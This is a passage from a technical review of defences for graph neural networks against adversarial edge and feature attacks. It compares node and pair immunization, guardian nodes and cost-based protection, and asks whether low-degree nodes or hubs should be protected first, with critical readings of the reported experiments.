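| Increase in robust nodes | 70% | 206% | 93% |

The article is inconsistent about which graph gained 294%. The introduction gives that figure for Reddit, and the results section lists the gains as 79%, 100% and 294%. The abstract lists them as 79%, 294% and 100%, which gives Cora-ML the 294% gain if the list follows the article's usual order of Citeseer, Cora-ML and Reddit. Cora-ML is very likely the correct graph, because it also gained by far the most from pair protection, and the results section reports that its number of robust nodes "nearly triples", which rules out a 100% gain. That description is still loose, since a 294% increase would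 almost quadruple the number.

On Citeseer and Reddit, node protection locked almost twice as many positions for an additional gain of only seven to nine percentage points. Pair protection seems to make better use of each lock, as one would expect, because it can leave harmless pairs open. The Cora-ML case studies show this more clearly. Immunizing 28 nodes made 420 more nodes robust, or 15 for each immune node, but it locked about 157,000 positions, more than 370 for each node gained. The 79 protected pairs in the earlier case study gained one robust node for every three positions. A defender would prefer node protection if the budget limits the number of decisions, and pair protection if it limits the number of blocked connections.

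Knowing the worst case helped here too, as AdvImmune-Node certified more nodes than every simpler selection rule on all three graphs. The best of those rules protected the nodes with the highest betweenness, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. Rules based on the similarity of neighbours did worse. On Cora-ML, only about 25% of the nodes that AdvImmune-Node chose shared a class with their neighbours, compared with about 70% of nodes generally.

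Node protection also held up better against an attack the defender had not planned for. Tao and colleagues kept the protected nodes and pairs fixed and measured accuracy under both the worst-case graph used in certification and metattack, an established attack method allowed to alter 20% of edges.

| Accuracy | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case graph, no protection | 66.6% | 74.4% | 63.1% |
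| Worst-case graph, 5% of pairs | 74.6% | 82.5% | 89.8% |
| Worst-case graph, 5% of nodes | 71.2% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| Metattack, no protection | 64.2% | 70.3% | 67.2% |
| Metattack, 5% of pairs | 61.4% | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Metattack, 5% of nodes | 72.5% | 76.1% | 82.1% |

Pair protection outperformed node protection on all three graphs against the attack it was built for, but did worse on all three against metattack. AdvImmune-Edge mostly locks the pairs that one calculated attack would use, so a different attack can change other pairs instead. Locking a node also protects many pairs that the calculated attack never touched. Some of node protection's advantage against metattack may come from locking more pairs, because the two budgets were not equal.

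### Results against injected nodes

The certificates discussed so far cover changes among existing nodes. The evidence on node injection comes from experiments with three known attacks (PGD, TDGIA and G-NIA). For each graph, Tao and colleagues chose 50 target nodes that the model classified correctly. Ten had the largest margins, ten had the smallest, and 30 were chosen at random. The attacker could add 50 nodes, each with the graph's average number of edges, and the defender could protect 10% of nodes or 10% of pairs.

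Node protection kept all 50 targets correctly classified under PGD and TDGIA on every graph. Without protection, accuracy under those two attacks ranged from 48% to 80%. Pair protection gave the same accuracy as no protection in eight of the nine combinations of graph and attack, and raised accuracy by six percentage points in the ninth.

G-NIA was harder to stop:

| Accuracy under G-NIA | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Reddit |
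|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 64% | 22% | 2% |
| 10% of pairs | 64% | 22% | 2% |
| 10% of nodes | 98% | 58% | 70% |
| 10% of nodes, with sample attack features | 100% | 92% | 100% |

The last row is from a variant in which the defender adds imitation malicious nodes to the graph before running AdvImmune-Node. The algorithm can then account for nodes with features unlike those of any existing node, which clearly helps. But G-NIA, the attack used in the test, also generated the imitation features, so the results do not show how much this preparation would help against an attack that generates features differently.

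The defender also had the large advantage of knowing the 50 targets in advance. Ten percent of Cora-ML is 281 nodes, so the defender could immunize every target and still protect 231 other nodes. A platform that doesn't know which accounts an attacker wants to influence would have to spread the same protection over the whole graph. The perfect scores against PGD and TDGIA are therefore best read as results for guarding a short list of important accounts.

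### Adding guardian nodes

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2024) uses the protection budget to add nodes instead of locking existing ones. Its system, ADGNN, is for dynamic graphs, which gain and lose nodes and edges over time. Before an attack, the platform adds guardian nodes, which are accounts it controls, and chooses their features and edges. The budget limits how many guardians it can add and how many edges each can have.

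Guardians can strengthen a vulnerable target. In the opening example, two false neighbours scoring −2 lowered a target's mean to −0.2. Connecting the target to a guardian that scores +2 would raise the mean to $(3-4+2)/6 \approx +0.17$, so the attack would not change the prediction.

Guardians can also mislead the attacker, who usually plans an attack with a model trained on the graph. If they distort what that model learns from the labelled nodes, the attacker will misjudge which false connections would work.

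ADGNN combines the two purposes in one objective, which it maximizes:

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{u} I_u\, s(-\Delta z_u) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{v} E_v\left[s(\Delta z_v) + \log(\Delta n_v + 1)\right].$$

The first sum covers the labelled training nodes $u$ and rewards lowering their scores for the correct class. $\Delta z_u$ is the change that the guardians cause in that score. $I_u$ gives more weight to training nodes with more influence on the targets' predictions. Li and colleagues estimate this influence by calculating how those predictions would shift if the training node counted slightly more. The second sum covers the targets $v$ and rewards a higher score for the class the model already predicts and more new neighbours, $\Delta n_v$. The function $s$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ balances the two purposes.

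$E_v$ measures how easily an attacker could change a target's prediction:

$$E_v = \frac{-\log(c\,g_v + b)}{\log(n_v + 1)},$$

where $g_v$ is the lead of the predicted class over its closest rival, $n_v$ is the number of neighbours, and $c$ and $b$ are constants. The score is highest for nodes with a small lead and few neighbours. Li and colleagues base it on a lower bound for the lead after an attack. In a model with one message-passing step, $k$ malicious neighbours multiply the original lead by $(n_v+1)/(n_v+1+k)$, and the bound then subtracts a term set by the model's weights. One malicious neighbour reduces the first part to 75% for a target with two neighbours, but only to 91% for a target with nine. The bound guides the placement of guardians and does not certify that any prediction is safe.

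There are far too many possible connections to search, so ADGNN improves the guardians gradually. They start with no edges and blank features. In each round, the algorithm samples some possible edges, favouring those to dissimilar training nodes, similar targets and nodes with few neighbours. It then adjusts the edge weights and features to raise the objective. At the end, it keeps only each guardian's strongest edges. On a Yelp graph with 716,847 nodes, the algorithm took about two hours per time step on average. A version without edge sampling ran out of memory even on the 28,085-node DBLP citation graph.

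Li and colleagues tested ADGNN on four graphs, each divided into ten time steps. The attacker and the defender could each add nodes equal to 1% of the graph, with no more edges per node than the graph's average. On Cora, that is about 27 guardians with three or four edges each. The table gives the range of accuracy across the Metattack, PRBCD and TDGIA attacks. The undefended model is RoLAND, a GNN for dynamic graphs.

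| | Cora | DBLP | Yelp | Amazon products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.1–77.2% | 51.1–52.5% | 51.3–51.8% | 23.1–23.2% |
| With ADGNN | 83.3–83.9% | 58.1–60.3% | 52.9–53.4% | 23.8–24.2% |

The gains of six to eight percentage points on Cora and DBLP are large for so few added nodes. On the two biggest graphs, the gains are at most 1.6 points, similar to the variation between runs. Guardians also worked alongside methods that clean the graph after an attack. With one such method, GNAT, they raised accuracy on DBLP from 56.5% to 59.2%.

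It is less clear that the guardians protect targets by strengthening them. The platform removes all guardians before it trains its model at the next time step, because they would harm training. If they are also absent when the model makes its predictions, they cannot dilute malicious messages, and any benefit must come from leading the attacker to a worse plan. In tests on DBLP and Yelp, combining the two parts of the objective worked better than using either alone. This supports designing guardians with both parts, but it doesn't establish that both work as intended.

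A defence that misleads the attacker depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Li and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who can access the platform's model, graph, labels and targets, and argue that a defence that works against this attacker should work against weaker ones. But the attacks in their experiments treat guardians as ordinary nodes, and the limit on edges is partly meant to make added nodes hard to detect. An attacker with that much access could presumably also find out which accounts the platform had created, remove them from a private copy of the graph and plan the attack on what remained.

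## Making vulnerable nodes more expensive to attack

Cost allocation suits safeguards that a defender can apply to many nodes but that don't fully protect them. A platform can manually review every new link for only a few accounts, but it can add a second login step to nearly all of them. Some accounts are also harder to attack even before the defender adds any protection. *GAIM* (2024), which introduces an attack on node features, gives the example of celebrities' social network accounts, which are often hard for attackers to access.

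Liao and colleagues designed RisKeeper for this kind of graded protection. The defender distributes a fixed total cost across the nodes, trying to minimize the damage an attacker with limited resources can do.

### The attacker's costs and the defender's total

The price of changing an edge is again $c_i + c_j$, the same for additions and deletions. If $E'$ is the set of changed edges and $A'$ is the adjacency matrix that results, the attacker solves

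$$\max_{A'} \; L(A') - \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\in E'} (c_i + c_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{(i,j)\in E'} (c_i + c_j) \le \epsilon.$$

$L(A')$ is the model's classification loss, which is high when the model gives the correct classes a low probability. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker dislikes spending, and $\epsilon$ is the most the attacker can spend. Higher costs can therefore make an attack unattractive or put it beyond the attacker's budget.

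The defender chooses the node costs that minimize this maximum, with a total of at most $\Delta$:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_N \,:\, \sum_i c_i \le \Delta} \;\; \max_{A'} \;\; L(A') - \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\in E'} (c_i + c_j).$$

Without $\Delta$, the defender could make every node too expensive to attack. Once the defender has used up $\Delta$, raising one node's cost means lowering another's.

The units of cost are arbitrary. In *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, a follow-up on fraud detection, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026) point out that multiplying all costs and the attacker's limit by the same number does not change the attacker's options. So doubling every cost with the limit fixed has the same effect as halving the limit.

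In the main experiments, Liao and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to $0.08|E|$ and $\lambda$ to $0.001/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph. The penalty can therefore never exceed 0.00008, while a model that guesses at random among Cora's seven classes has an average loss of about 1.95. At that setting, the penalty has almost no effect on the attacker's choices, and only the budget limit constrains them. The documentation for the code, *Adversarial Training for RisKeeper in Value at Adversarial Risk*, gives a different formula for $\lambda$, so the penalty in the actual runs may have been larger.

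### Searching for the worst affordable attack

An edge either changes or stays as it is, so the attacker cannot improve an attack by following a gradient in small steps. RisKeeper gets around this with a method that Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) developed in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* for attacks in which every change costs the same:

1. Give every node pair a number $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, instead of a yes or no, for how strongly the attack changes it.
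2. Move all the numbers a small step in the direction that raises the attacker's objective fastest.
3. Project the result onto the cost limit, which means replacing it with the closest set of numbers that lie between 0 and 1 and cost no more than $\epsilon$ in total. Return to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is complete.
4. Treat each final number as a probability and draw a yes or no for every pair. Repeat the draw until it fits the limit.

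The costs do most of their work in the projection. If $a$ is the list of raw numbers after a gradient step and $c$ is the list of edge costs, the projected list is

$$s = P_{[0,1]}(a - \mu c),$$

where $P_{[0,1]}$ raises negative numbers to 0 and lowers numbers above 1 to 1. If the raw numbers already fit the limit, $\mu$ is 0. Otherwise the algorithm searches for the $\mu$ at which the total cost is exactly $\epsilon$. Every edge loses $\mu$ times its own cost, so expensive edges lose more.

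Suppose three edges have raw numbers of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, each edge costs 1 and the limit is 1. The right value of $\mu$ is 0.35. Subtracting it gives 0.55, 0.45 and −0.05, and the last becomes 0. The projected attack is (0.55, 0.45, 0), which costs exactly 1.

Now the defender doubles the cost of the first edge. The new $\mu$ is 0.32, and the first edge loses twice that amount:

$$(0.9 - 0.64,\;\; 0.8 - 0.32,\;\; 0.3 - 0.32) \;\to\; (0.26,\; 0.48,\; 0).$$

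The attack still uses the attacker's whole budget, since $2 \times 0.26 + 0.48 = 1$, but it has shifted from the first edge toward the second. The final draw shifts it further, because fully changing the first edge now takes 2 units of budget and the attacker has only 1. No permitted attack can include that edge, although the relaxed solution still uses 0.52 of the budget on it.

*ATEX-CF* (2026) reports the same kind of displacement in a different setting. It explains a GNN's prediction by searching for small sets of edge changes that alter it. Raising the cost of additions made the search rely more on deletions, and additions disappeared once a single one cost more than the whole budget. The search also changed fewer predictions, so the deletions were poorer substitutes. A defender who makes one attack too expensive therefore gains only the difference in effectiveness between that attack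 and the next best one.

### Learning where to put the costs

RisKeeper uses a second GNN, also a GCN, to assign each node a cost based on the graph and the node features, rather than choosing each cost separately. This builds in Liao and colleagues' expectation that nodes with similar features and surroundings need similar protection.

Training starts with a surrogate, a GCN trained on the clean graph to stand in for the model under attack. The surrogate also predicts classes for the unlabelled nodes, so that the simulated attack can target nodes across the whole graph. The algorithm then alternates between running the attack against the current costs and adjusting the cost network by gradient descent with that attack held fixed. At the end, it scales the costs down if they add up to more than $\Delta$.

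The defender's half of this loop is simpler than the minimax formula suggests. While the attack is fixed, the altered graph is fixed too, and the classification loss no longer depends on the costs. Only the penalty term does, and its derivative with respect to one node's cost is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial c_i}\left(-\lambda \sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}(c_i + c_j)\right) = -\lambda \sum_j s_{ij}.$$

Gradient descent therefore raises a node's cost in proportion to how heavily the current attack uses its edges. The increase does not depend directly on how much damage each change does. In the three-edge example, the endpoints of the first edge would get the largest increase, since 0.55 is the largest number. After their cost doubles, the attack shifts and the endpoints of the second edge get the largest increase.

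This problem of a changing target also led Tao and colleagues to abandon the gradient for their final choice of immune nodes. RisKeeper handles it by repeating the attack many times, which is reasonable, but Liao and colleagues prove only the projection formula, not that the alternation converges to the best costs. The method also provides no certificate. Its results measure the damage from one attack algorithm, and a better attack might do more.

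### How much of the gain comes from placement

Liao and colleagues tested RisKeeper on two citation graphs and two Amazon graphs, in which edges join products that customers often buy together. They compared the learned costs with equal costs, random costs and two simple rules. One rule gives more protection to nodes with few edges, and the other to nodes with a low clustering coefficient, which measures how many of a node's neighbours are joined to each other. The table gives test accuracy under an evasion attack with a cost limit of $0.08|E|$.

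| Node costs | Cora | Citeseer | Amazon Computers | Amazon Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost protection | 29.0% | 21.2% | 42.7% | 47.5% |
| Random | 57.3% | 48.9% | 71.4% | 80.1% |
| Based on degree | 74.3% | 64.9% | 75.6% | 82.6% |
| Based on clustering | 74.6% | 58.9% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Equal | 74.6% | 65.9% | 78.8% | 85.4% |
| Learned | 79.5% | 70.7% | 81.9% | 87.4% |
| No attack | 81.1% | 71.6% | 88.2% | 92.7% |

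On Cora, equal costs raise accuracy from 29.0% to 74.6%. Learned costs raise it to 79.5%, so placing the costs well accounts for only 4.9 of the 50.5 percentage points gained.

The first gain mainly reflects an unusual starting point, in which the attacker faces no penalty for changes and so has no effective limit. Nearly every other analysis limits the attacker from the start. When Xu and colleagues let their attack change 20% of Cora's edges, an undefended GCN still classified 59.8% of test nodes correctly, so an accuracy of 29.0% implies an attacker with far more freedom.

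Equal costs, by contrast, amount to an ordinary limit on the number of changes. The code's documentation uses the version of Cora with 5,069 edges, for which $0.08|E|$ is about 406 units of cost. Liao and colleagues set the defender's total to $0.995|V|$, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes, so each node costs 0.995 and each edge change costs 1.99. The attacker can therefore make about 200 changes, or 4% of the graph's edges. Xu and colleagues measured 72.1% accuracy with a limit of 5%, which is consistent with the 74.6% here.

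The fairer measure of RisKeeper is therefore the share of the damage under equal costs that it prevents. On Cora, accuracy under equal costs is 6.5 points below the unattacked level, and RisKeeper's learned costs recover three quarters of that loss. They recover 84% on Citeseer, but only about a third on Amazon Computers and just over a quarter on Amazon Photo, where the two-point gain is about the size of the variation between runs. The advantage also shrinks when the attacker has a larger budget.

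Poor placement of protection lowers accuracy more than good placement raises it. On Cora, random costs lowered accuracy by 17.3 points compared with equal costs, because they left some nodes with low costs. Adding a false edge between two nodes that cost 0.1 each costs the attacker 0.2, so the attacker can add ten such edges for the same total cost as one between average nodes.

The weak result for the degree rule is only weak evidence about versions in which protection falls more slowly with degree. Liao and colleagues based the cost on the exponential of the negative degree. If this formula is applied as written, a node with five edges gets about 1/55 of the protection of a node with one edge, and a hub gets almost none.

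Learned costs also gave the highest accuracy in the poisoning tests on all four graphs. On Cora, accuracy was 79.1% with learned costs and 69.8% with equal costs. The paper's comparison with other defences lists 73.9% for equal costs in what appears to be the same setting, which would reduce the gain from 9.3 points to 5.2. The gains were 5.9 points on Citeseer, 3.2 on Amazon Computers and 1.0 on Amazon Photo. According to the documentation, these tests reused the changes from the evasion attack and trained a new model on the altered graph. An attacker who planned for the retraining could presumably do more damage.

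The paper tests against such an attacker only once, using a cost-aware version of metattack on Cora with limits of $0.01|E|$ to $0.03|E|$. Learned costs beat equal costs by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, no more than the variation between runs. Liao and colleagues conclude that learned costs work against other untargeted attacks, but these differences are too small to establish that.

### A ceiling on what placement could do

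The experimental settings raise a further doubt about the 4.9 points. According to the documentation, the cost network keeps every node's cost between 0 and 1, and the paper also gives 1 as the budget for a single node. An edge change can therefore cost at most 2. An attacker on Cora has a budget of about 406, which is enough for any 202 changes, however the defender distributes the costs. With equal costs of 0.995, it is enough for any 203. Learned costs could therefore prevent at most one more change than equal costs would, which could hardly preserve 4.9 points of accuracy against an attacker who always finds the best attack within the budget.

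One possible explanation is that the learned costs added up to much less than the permitted total. *Implementation of Baseline Models in Value at Adversarial Risk*, the documentation for the comparison code, gives the simple allocations the same total as the learned costs. If that total averaged 0.5 per node, equal costs would allow about 400 changes, and learned costs could do meaningfully better by reaching 1 at the most important nodes. But 400 changes are 8% of Cora's edges, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest an accuracy near 69% at that level, not 74.6%.

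The attack may also have been weaker in some runs than in others. According to the two sets of documentation, one program learns the costs and tests them under evasion, and a separate program tests the simple allocations. Both use a gradient search that finds a good attack but not necessarily the best, so some of the gap could come from differences between the programs. The metattack test ran learned and equal costs through the same program, and the gap nearly vanished.

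When the total allows almost every node to have the maximum cost, a defender has little to decide, so none of this counts against cost allocation. A clearer test would give the defender a much smaller total, such as 0.3 per node, and use the same attack on every allocation.

### Whether real costs behave this way

RisKeeper assumes that the attacker knows every node's cost and stays within a known spending limit. The first assumption is cautious, but the second is less so, because a defender rarely knows what an attacker can spend. RisKeeper uses a single limit for the whole graph, whereas *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) sets a separate budget for each gang, on the view that a group whose accounts have more connections probably has more resources.

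Adding the costs of the two endpoints is harder to justify. On a platform where anyone can follow anyone, a fraudster can create an edge to a well-protected account by following it from an account they already own. The sum includes the target's cost even though the target's protection does not prevent the new edge. Multi-factor authentication, for example, stops an attacker from logging in as the target but not from following it.

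RisKeeper's formula also counts the cost of breaking into an account once for every edge. If breaking in costs 1, ten false links from that account cost at least 10 under the formula. In practice, the attacker breaks in once and adds the other nine links at almost no extra cost. Costs that look sufficient under the formula could therefore fail to stop an attacker who concentrates on a few accounts.

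Adding an edge can also have a different cost from deleting one. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim give the example of online reviews, where posting a review of a popular product creates an edge at almost no cost, while reusing an old account is costly. They set separate costs for adding and deleting edges and for each type of relation, such as reviews by the same user or purchases with the same card.

Protecting only the target does not prevent indirect attacks. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) describes one that reaches a heavily guarded sensor through other sensors with correlated readings. This is less of a problem for RisKeeper because it raises costs wherever the simulated attack makes changes. However, RisKeeper is designed for attacks on overall accuracy, and Liao and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work.

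A good allocation also depends on the surrogate ranking nodes roughly as the real model would. Attacks planned on one model often work on another. Zügner and colleagues found that theirs did, and that a direct attack could still do significant damage when the attacker saw only 10% of the graph. This supports using a surrogate to find dangerous changes, but it doesn't show that the surrogate ranks nodes the same way. Liao and colleagues used GCNs for both the surrogate and the real model, so they didn't test what happens when the two differ.

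The strength of the simulated attack matters too. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim first tested nonlinear fraud detectors with a set of attacks that included a cost-aware gradient attack. Adding a slower attack that scores every possible change at each step lowered the detectors' worst-case AUC by a median of 0.108, which is a large drop. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random fraudulent node above a random legitimate one. The gradient attack in RisKeeper may similarly underestimate what an attacker could do with the same budget.

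### Choosing what to harden when costs are uncertain

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim also asked which relation a platform should make harder to manipulate. They measured the attack budget at which a detector that uses the graph stops outperforming one that uses only node features. In one of their synthetic graphs, the lowest-cost attack that achieves this deletes identity links between fraudsters and adds a few behaviour links. It needs a budget of $3.2\,c_{\text{id}} + 1.45$, where $c_{\text{id}}$ is the cost of deleting an identity link, so raising that cost from 1 to 2 raises the required budget from 4.65 to 7.85. Raising the cost of manipulating the graph's third relation doesn't change the required budget, because the attack doesn't use that relation. Raising the cost of deleting identity links also stops helping once a different attack costs less.

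More generally, hardening a relation in their model helps only if every attack that needs the smallest budget uses that relation. In 16 test cases, nearly all on synthetic graphs, 85% of the possible choices of a single relation to harden had no effect on the required budget. A simple calculation still found the best choice in 15 of the 16. It divides the damage that one change to a relation can do by the budget that change uses, and picks the relation with the highest ratio. Picking the relation that takes the least budget to change, the most informative one or the one with the largest weight in the model was right in at most seven cases. These results are for a linear model, and the same calculation was right on only two of five graphs for a detector built from decision trees.

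Using the ratio might improve RisKeeper's update, which accounts for how often the attacker uses a node but not for how much harm each change causes. Nobody seems to have tried this for node costs.

Any such calculation needs the true costs, which neither paper measured. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim tested the effect of errors by having a defender choose which relations to use based on cost estimates that were often wrong by a factor of two or more. In 11 of 40 trials, the resulting detector did worse under attack than one that ignored the graph, in one case by 0.673 AUC. Overestimates caused the damage by leading the defender to trust relations that were cheap to attack.

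A defender can guard against this by planning with the lowest plausible costs, since protection that holds at those costs also holds at higher ones. In the trials, this prevented the failures when the range of plausible costs was wide enough, but it also removed the benefit because the defender almost always ended up ignoring the graph.

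## Whether to protect low-degree nodes or hubs

AdvImmune-Node and RisKeeper both have to simulate attacks before they can allocate protection, whereas a simple structural rule needs only the graph. A defender who wants to protect the nodes with the fewest or most edges can count each node's edges, sort the nodes, and repeat this every day as the graph changes. Simulating attacks is much slower, especially on large graphs. When Ngo and colleagues ran seven attacks on OGB-arXiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, only three finished within the 120-hour limit, and one of those was a deliberately naive baseline.

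A structural rule also doesn't depend on a surrogate model or a particular attack, so a poor simulation can't affect which nodes it selects. But researchers disagree about whether to protect low-degree nodes or hubs first.

### The case for low-degree nodes

Averaging makes well-connected nodes harder to flip. In the opening example, two false neighbours scoring −2 lowered the mean of a target with two neighbours to −0.2. If the target has ten neighbours scoring +1, the same attack leaves

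$$\frac{11-4}{13} \approx +0.54.$$

The attacker would need six false edges to make this mean negative.

Ngo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. Their benchmark uses 50 targets, all correctly classified before the attack. Most earlier studies used 40: the ten nodes with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest and 20 chosen at random, a sample that contains few well-connected nodes. The benchmark keeps the two margin groups, reduces the random group to ten, and adds the ten nodes with the most edges and the ten with the fewest. The attacker could make between one and five changes for each target, regardless of its degree.

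In the poisoning tests on three citation graphs, undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets. Across all targets on these graphs, the average misclassification rate under the same attacks was about 28% with one change and 52% with five. Low-degree nodes were much more vulnerable than high-degree ones, and Ngo and colleagues suggest that future defences prioritize them instead of protecting every node equally.

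They did not test that suggestion by allocating any protection, and they compared only the extremes of each graph, so their results tell us little about the nodes in between. Most nodes in a sparse graph also have a low degree. The average node in Cora has about four edges, so a defender who can lock 5% of nodes would still have to choose among many that qualify. The rule seems better suited to cost allocation, which can give many nodes a little extra protection, although the degree-based costs in RisKeeper's tests did slightly worse than equal costs on most graphs.

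Liao and colleagues mention a related rule that they didn't test. It gives more protection to nodes with small entries in the leading eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix. These entries tend to be large for nodes whose neighbours are well connected, so the rule depends on more than a node's own edges.

Having many edges also helps a node only if most of its neighbours agree with it. Suppose a target scores +1 and has five neighbours scoring +1 and five scoring −1. The mean over the target and its neighbours is 1/11, and adding one false neighbour that scores −2 changes it to −1/12. The benchmark includes a graph roughly like this, Squirrel, whose edges often join nodes of different classes. Squirrel has at least 40 edges per node, but the best evasion attack on an undefended GCN flipped 70% of its targets there with one change, compared with 32% on Cora. A degree rule that works within a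 citation graph could therefore be misleading on a graph like Squirrel.

### The case for hubs

The immunization tests instead support protecting central nodes. Tao and colleagues found that AdvImmune-Node selected nodes with higher betweenness than the rest, and that protecting the nodes with the highest betweenness worked best among the simple rules. They conclude that a node's position in the whole graph matters more for robustness than its immediate surroundings.

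Nodes with high betweenness often have high degree, but not always. Suppose a node with two edges is the only link between two groups of ten nodes. It lies on the shortest path between all 100 pairs of nodes from different groups, so it has high betweenness, but a rule that protects hubs would rank it near the bottom. Tao and colleagues compared betweenness with random selection and with rules based on similarity. They didn't test protecting either high-degree or low-degree nodes, so their results support protecting nodes with high betweenness but don't show that protecting hubs would work as well.

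*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* gives a mathematical reason to worry about hubs. The paper considers an attacker who can change the features of every node but not the edges. It simplifies a GCN by removing the nonlinear function between steps, then asks which change to the features shifts the model's scores the most. The attacker's budget $\gamma$ limits the sum of the squared changes. The best perturbation is

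$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\lVert \tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf{1} \rVert}\; w_1^{\top}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $w_1$ is the combination of features that the model's weights respond to most strongly. The graph determines how much to change each node, and the weights determine which features to change. Row $i$ is the change at node $i$, and its size is proportional to $\sqrt{d_i+1}$, where $d_i$ is the node's degree, not counting the self-edge.

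The square root comes from the GCN's weighting. Write $\hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$ for one step of message passing. Each row of $\tilde A$ adds up to that node's entry in $\tilde D$, so

$$\hat A\,\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf{1} = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\mathbf{1} = \tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf{1}.$$

A perturbation with this pattern keeps its full strength through any number of steps, and no other pattern can grow. The attacker therefore loses nothing by using it.

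For nodes with 3 and 99 edges, the sizes are in the ratio $\sqrt{4}$ to $\sqrt{100}$, or 2 to 10. The budget counts squared changes, so the hub receives $100/4 = 25$ times as much of it. Experiments support this pattern, since replacing it with a random one on graphs with continuous features reduced the attack's damage by a factor of four to five.

This result is about features, and the paper leaves edge changes as an open problem. The derivation holds $\hat A$ fixed, whereas a structural attack changes it, so the result is only a hint about which edges or nodes a defender should lock.

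Even for features, the formula measures how far scores move, not how many predictions change. The scores shift in the same pattern as the perturbation, so the hub's scores move five times as far as those of the node with three edges. The hub's shift contributes 25 times as much to the squared total, but it can change only one prediction. The paper also notes that repeated message passing pulls a GCN's ordinary scores towards values proportional to $\sqrt{d_i+1}$. If the gap between the hub's top two scores was also about five times as large before the perturbation, the hub's prediction is no more likely to change than the other node's.

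The attack also does not depend on any one hub. In a graph the size of the Cora version described earlier (2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges), the values of $d_i+1$ add up to 12,623. A hub with 99 edges would receive $100/12{,}623$, or about 0.8%, of the attacker's budget. If the defender made that hub's features unmodifiable, the attacker could use the same pattern on the remaining nodes, and the largest possible squared shift would fall by at most 0.8%.

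### Easy targets and useful intermediaries

Part of the disagreement disappears once a defender separates nodes that are easy to flip from nodes that are useful for harming others. A node with two edges can be easy to flip but of little use for attacking other nodes, while a hub can be hard to flip but useful for attacking them. Ngo and colleagues measured how often an attack flipped its target. AdvImmune-Node looks for nodes whose protection helps the whole graph, and many of the nodes that benefit are not protected.

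When the attacker has a single target, the separation principle changes, and the best protection pattern depends on each node's influence on that target instead of its degree. With one message-passing step, the influence of a neighbour $u$ on the target $t$ is the weight the GCN gives $u$'s message, $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_t+1)}$.

Suppose $t$ has three edges. A neighbour that also has three edges has an influence of $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$ on $t$, while a hub with 99 edges has an influence of only $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. But the hub has 33 times as many neighbours. If every neighbour of both nodes has three edges, the hub's total influence is 4.95, compared with 0.75 for the smaller node. Someone protecting the whole graph should therefore worry more about the hub, even though the small neighbour is the greater concern when protecting one known account.

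Attacks through neighbours can be nearly as effective as direct ones. On Cora, SepAttack, the attack in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, flipped 23% of targets by changing five of the target's own features and 19% by changing five features among its neighbours. On Citeseer, the figures were 19.5% and 15.5%. Protecting only the easy targets would still allow many attacks through their neighbours.

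The choice of model affects how dangerous a hub is. Suppose an attacker connects a target with three edges to a hostile node with one. A GCN gives the hostile node's message a weight of $1/\sqrt{5 \times 3} \approx 0.26$, where each node's degree includes the new edge and a self-loop. If the hostile node is instead a hub with 99 edges, the weight is $1/\sqrt{5 \times 101} \approx 0.04$, so the low-degree node is more useful to the attacker when both nodes have equally harmful features.

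π-PPNP, the model in the immunization tests, has no such discount. The chance that its random walk moves from the target to a new neighbour depends only on the target's degree. Hubs may therefore have been more useful to the attacker in those tests than they would be against a GCN.

### How the attacker's budget changes the ranking

The two sets of experiments also gave the attacker very different budgets. Ngo and colleagues allowed at most five changes for any target. Tao and colleagues used the local budget of $\max(d-6, 0)$, which allowed no changes to the outgoing edges of a node with six edges, but 93 changes if the node had 99.

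The table shows how much this matters in the averaging example, where the target and all its original neighbours score +1 and the attacker uses the whole budget on edges to nodes scoring −2.

| Target's degree | Mean after two changes | Changes allowed by $\max(d-6,0)$ | Mean after those changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.20 | 0 | +1.00 |
| 6 | +0.33 | 0 | +1.00 |
| 10 | +0.54 | 4 | +0.20 |
| 14 | +0.65 | 8 | −0.04 |
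| 30 | +0.82 | 24 | −0.31 |

On the same graph and with the same model, a budget of two changes flips only the node with two edges, while the budget from the immunization tests flips only the two best-connected nodes.

In the immunization tests, the attacker probably had no local budget for changing most nodes' outgoing edges. That budget was zero for nodes with six edges or fewer, and the node and edge counts imply average degrees of about 3.5 on Citeseer, 5.7 on Cora-ML and 4.6 on Reddit. Immunizing one of these low-degree nodes could only stop the attacker from changing other nodes' edges to it, since its outgoing edges were already safe. Immunizing a hub also removed a large local budget. The tests therefore probably favoured hubs, which may partly explain the strong result for betweenness.

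The low-degree nodes were not safe, however. At most a third of Cora-ML's nodes were certifiably robust before immunization, so the vulnerable nodes probably included many whose outgoing edges the attacker could not alter. Changes elsewhere in the graph must have harmed them. This supports the idea that well-connected nodes can spread harm, although the budget rule gave the attacker unusual freedom to use them.

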